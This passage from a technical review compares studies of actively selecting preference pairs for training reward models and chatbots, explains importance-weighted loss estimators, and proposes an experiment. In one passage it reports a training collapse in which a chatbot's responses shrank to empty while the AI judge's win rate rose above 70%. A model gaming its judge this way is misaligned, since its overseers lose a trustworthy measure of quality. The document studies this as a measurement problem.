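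Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of chatbot, judge and task. These included all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family, where it led by 3 to 19 percentage points. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where random selection reached 85.1% and the active rule 66.4%.

The active rule also took about 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The three extra minutes of computing are a serious drawback if a cheap AI judge provides the labels, but they matter much less if each cycle also needs a batch of human labels at $1 or more each.

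The active rule did help in some fragile settings. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, some runs with random selection collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with the other. With the active rule, accuracy barely changed. But when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with the weakest judge, the active rule led to a collapse. Accuracy fell by 9 points on average, compared with a 1-point rise under random selection. Each setting had only three runs, so a single collapse can produce an average drop of this size.

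The collapses also show how misleading a win rate can be. In one of the Gemma experiments, the responses got shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, while the chatbot's win rate according to the judge rose above 70%.

### Why the results disagree

The five studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| Study | What the pairs trained | Source of the responses | Who labelled the training pairs | Best active rule against random |
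|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Small network on fixed embeddings | One language model at a time | A reward model | Better |
| Zhao and Jun | Linear layer on a frozen network | An existing data set | People | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Full reward model and chatbot | Thirty language models | A language model | Better |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot | The chatbot in training | A reward model | Better |
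| Oh and colleagues | Chatbot | The chatbot in training | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Mixed, more often worse |

The last two studies disagree less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which closely resembles the one that Lin and colleagues found unreliable. The result from Oh and colleagues is good evidence against the rule they tested, but weak evidence against rules that select varied pairs.

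It is harder to explain why large predicted gaps worked so well for Melikidze and colleagues, but the main reason is probably their pool of responses. Thirty language models, ranging from very small to large, wrote the responses, so quality varies greatly and a large predicted gap usually reflects a real difference. A separate ensemble also estimates the scores and their uncertainty. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, one chatbot wrote all the candidates and the predicted gaps came from its own probabilities, so many large gaps may have been errors or reflected trivial differences in wording.

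Whether the pairs train a reward model or a chatbot also matters, as the two right-hand columns of the RewardBench table show. DeltaQwen, which always treats a 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, was the best rule for the DPO chatbot and by far the worst for the reward model. InfoMax was slightly better than random selection for the reward model and clearly worse for the chatbot. A chatbot trained with DPO can improve by imitating good responses and avoiding bad ones, whereas a reward model has to score many kinds of responses, including mediocre ones, so results for one don't reliably predict results for the other.

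Oh and colleagues argue that strong language models need only slight adjustment, so selection can improve them little. Lin and colleagues report that selection rules perform more similarly on larger models and on noisy data. But the clear gains on RewardBench 2 came from an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any that Oh and colleagues trained, so size alone can't explain the disagreement. None of the five studies trained a model near the size of today's leading ones.

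The choice of judge can also make active selection look better than it is. Shen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues each used one reward model both to label pairs and to grade the results, so a selection rule could score well by picking pairs that quickly reveal that model's quirks. A benchmark or a set of held-out human choices is a more independent test.

Most of these judges can't produce cyclic preferences, which are one important source of the misspecification that weighting is meant to address, because they score each response separately. This applies to the reward models and to the language model that Melikidze and colleagues used, which rated four qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. A trained model may still be too simple to reproduce these judges' preferences. Only the human labels and those from the GPT-5 judges came from direct comparisons of two responses.

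Selected data can also work well for one model but poorly for another. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Gemma on different data, then trained each on the same three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. Companies often keep preference data longer than the model used to select it, so pairs chosen for today's reward model may not suit its successor.

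### Weights for labels drawn one at a time

Evidence on whether correction improves a trained model comes mostly from image recognition and regression. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) considered a team that labels M of the N items in a pool, one at a time without repeats. An item can be a pair of responses. Let q_m be the probability of choosing the item drawn at step m, given the earlier draws.

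Dividing each loss by Nq_m and averaging gives a biased estimate, because the team can no longer draw the items it has already labelled. The remedy is to add those items back. After step m, the estimate of the pool's average loss is

(loss on item m) / (N q_m) + (1/N) × (sum of the losses on all earlier items).

The first term estimates the contribution of the items still unlabeled before step m, and the second is the known contribution of the items already labeled. Each of the M estimates is unbiased, so their average is too. But an item labeled early enters more of these estimates than one labeled late, so the weights are unequal even if every draw is uniform. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first item labeled gets a weight of 1.099 and the last gets 0.901.

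Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth removed this imbalance with a better-chosen average of the same estimates. The resulting weight on item m is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

The weighted average loss is called the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. If every draw is uniform, the term in square brackets is zero and every weight is 1. In the same pool of 1,000, the first item gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. When the team labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is exact.

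The weights can also reduce variance. Suppose the team could draw each unlabelled item with probability proportional to its loss. If S is the total loss of these items, then q_m is the item's loss divided by S, and the first term of the estimate becomes S/N. Adding the known losses then gives exactly the pool's average loss, whichever item the team drew. The team doesn't know the losses before labelling, but a selection rule that roughly predicts them still gives part of this reduction. Every unlabelled item must still have some chance of being drawn.

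### Overfitting bias and selection bias

For linear regression on curved data, training with these weights gave a clearly lower test loss than training without them. The model is misspecified, since a straight line can't fit a curve, so this result is expected.

Farquhar and colleagues then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using unbalanced training data with some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from estimates of the network's loss without increasing the variance of those estimates. But networks trained with the weights had slightly worse test loss and accuracy than those trained without them. In further tests on clothing images, on balanced digits and with another type of network, the weights either made little difference or made the results slightly worse.

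Their explanation involves two opposing biases. An active rule picks difficult items, so the unweighted loss on the selected items overstates the loss on the pool. Overfitting lowers the training loss, because a flexible network fits its training items better than new ones. Suppose a network's true loss is 0.50, and that hard selected items raise the measured loss by 0.10 while overfitting lowers it by 0.10. The unweighted training loss is then correct only because the two errors cancel. Weighting removes only the first error, so the weighted loss is 0.40. On this account, selecting hard items acts as a makeshift form of regularisation, and weighting removes that effect.

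The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Overfitting bias was small compared with selection bias for linear regression, about the same size but opposite in sign for the digits, and larger for the clothing images.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested the explanation that overfitting makes the weights useless, using networks that overfit less. These networks average the predictions of shallow and deep versions of themselves and favour the shallow ones when data are scarce. If the explanation is right, the weights should improve test performance in these networks. Over 40 runs on each of nine regression data sets, overfitting was milder than in a standard alternative and the weights again removed the bias from loss estimates, but they did not change test performance. The paper is inconsistent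 about whether selection bias exceeded overfitting bias in these networks, which makes the test less decisive.

Murray and colleagues propose a simpler reason, which is that weights add variance. They also object to the idea that overfitting can cancel the bias from training on the wrong mix of items. Overfitting shows up as variance, and a model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Neither term can be negative, so neither can offset the other, and a low training loss doesn't make up for the wrong mix.

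This second explanation seems more convincing, and it implies that weighting should help more as the number of labels grows. Suppose that with 1,000 labels, unweighted training estimates a win rate with a bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0004. Its mean squared error is 0.0004 + 0.0004 = 0.0008. If weighting removes the bias but doubles the variance, the error is still 0.0008. With 4,000 labels, both variances fall by three-quarters, so the error is 0.0005 without weights and 0.0002 with them. A null result on a small data set is therefore compatible with a real benefit on a large one, provided that the model is misspecified enough for the bias to persist.

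The choice of weights for training is separate from the choice for testing. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights to evaluate a finished model on actively chosen test labels, because the model isn't fitted to those labels and so can't overfit to them. Of the 15 widely cited papers they checked on active learning with neural networks and images, only two mentioned the bias from active selection, and neither corrected it.

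### Weights in very flexible networks

A network flexible enough to fit every label can make the weights irrelevant to where training ends up. Take two pairs with weights of 1 and 10, and let d₁ and d₂ be the score gaps in favour of the responses that the raters chose. The total loss is

log(1 + exp(−d₁)) + 10 log(1 + exp(−d₂)),

which approaches zero as both gaps grow. So does the unweighted loss. The weights affect how fast each gap grows, but not the direction in which training pushes it. Farquhar and colleagues note that Byrd and Lipton had already questioned the value of importance weights in deep learning in 2019.

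Reward models are somewhere in between. Teams often train them for a single pass, which ends long before every loss is near zero, so a pair with a weight of 10 still contributes ten times as much to its one update as it would with a weight of 1. A frozen network with a trainable final layer usually can't fit every label, and weights affect it the same way they affect linear regression.

Another option is to train without weights and adjust the predictions afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), this gave a lower weighted loss than training on the weighted loss, including when the weights were inverse probabilities meant to balance the data. This kind of adjustment suits weights that depend on the outcome, such as extra weight for a rare disease. Selection weights depend on the pair and not on the label, so a model that predicts every pair correctly needs no adjustment, and there is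 no simple formula for correcting a model that gets some pairs wrong.

Weights can make a large difference when selection badly distorts the data and the selection probabilities are correct. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a medical model that learns only from patients whom doctors chose to test. The doctors' choices depended on the model's inputs and on another factor that the model didn't use, and this selection reversed the model's ranking of patients. Weights based on the inputs alone made no difference, while weights based on the true testing probabilities brought the ranking score to 0.638, where 0.5 is chance. In a labelling lottery, the computer sets the probabilities, so they are known unless raters skip some of the chosen pairs.

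Davy and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for weighted pairs. They built an artificial task in which 0.9% of the pairs accounted for 93% of the total loss. Sampling the important pairs more often, with the right weights, reduced the variance of the estimated loss up to 121-fold compared with uniform pair sampling. With image and graph embeddings, they report that a weighted sample of informative pairs performs nearly as well as the full set. They contrast this with the common practice of training on the hardest pairs without correction, which earlier work found brought no consistent gains.

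In theory, if the model is misspecified, such uncorrected training should stop improving before it matches the result of training on all pairs. Davy and colleagues' results make weighting more promising for reward models, but they don't settle whether it helps, because human preference labels are noisier than the losses the researchers computed.

### The missing test on reward models

No published experiment seems to compare weighted and unweighted training of a reward model on actively selected pairs. Several recent papers weight or correct the same Bradley-Terry loss for other purposes. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives more weight to preference data that improve performance on a chosen target. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) weights each pair when retraining a reward model so that the model relies less on surface cues. Frankel and colleagues correct a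 biased AI judge and test the method on a linear reward model, but they don't use active selection.

The deciding experiment would need a pool in which every pair already has a human label, such as the Anthropic data that Zhao and Jun used. It could run as follows:

1. Set aside a random fifth of the pairs for testing.
2. Draw training pairs by lottery, with half of the budget following an active rule and half uniform, and record every probability.
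3. Train one reward model on the drawn pairs without weights and another on the same pairs with inverse probability weights. Train a third on a uniform draw of the same size.
4. Repeat with 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 labels, once with a frozen network and a linear layer, and once with the whole network trainable.
5. Replace the human labels with simulated ones from a Bradley-Terry model that the linear layer can represent exactly, and run the linear-layer comparison again.

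Comparing results with and without weights on the same drawn pairs separates the effect of correction from the effect of selection, which none of the five preference studies can do. The simulated labels are a control because the model is correctly specified for them, so the weights should not help and should reduce precision somewhat. If the weights help with human labels, and help more as the budget grows, misspecification is the likely reason. If they make no difference even with 16,000 labels, selection bias in that pool is too small to matter for training.

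The main measure should be average logistic loss on the test pairs. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so it can miss large errors in the predicted probabilities. It is also noisy. If two reward models disagree about the winner in 10% of 10,000 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than the accuracy gap between many selection rules.

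Researchers could also check the error bars for the linear layer. They would fit the layer to every training pair, repeat the lottery that selects pairs for labeling a few hundred times, and count how often a 95% interval based on the lottery error contains the full-pool weights. They could also test augmented weighting, with a small penalty to keep the corrected loss from falling without limit. The labels already exist, so the experiment would need only computing time.
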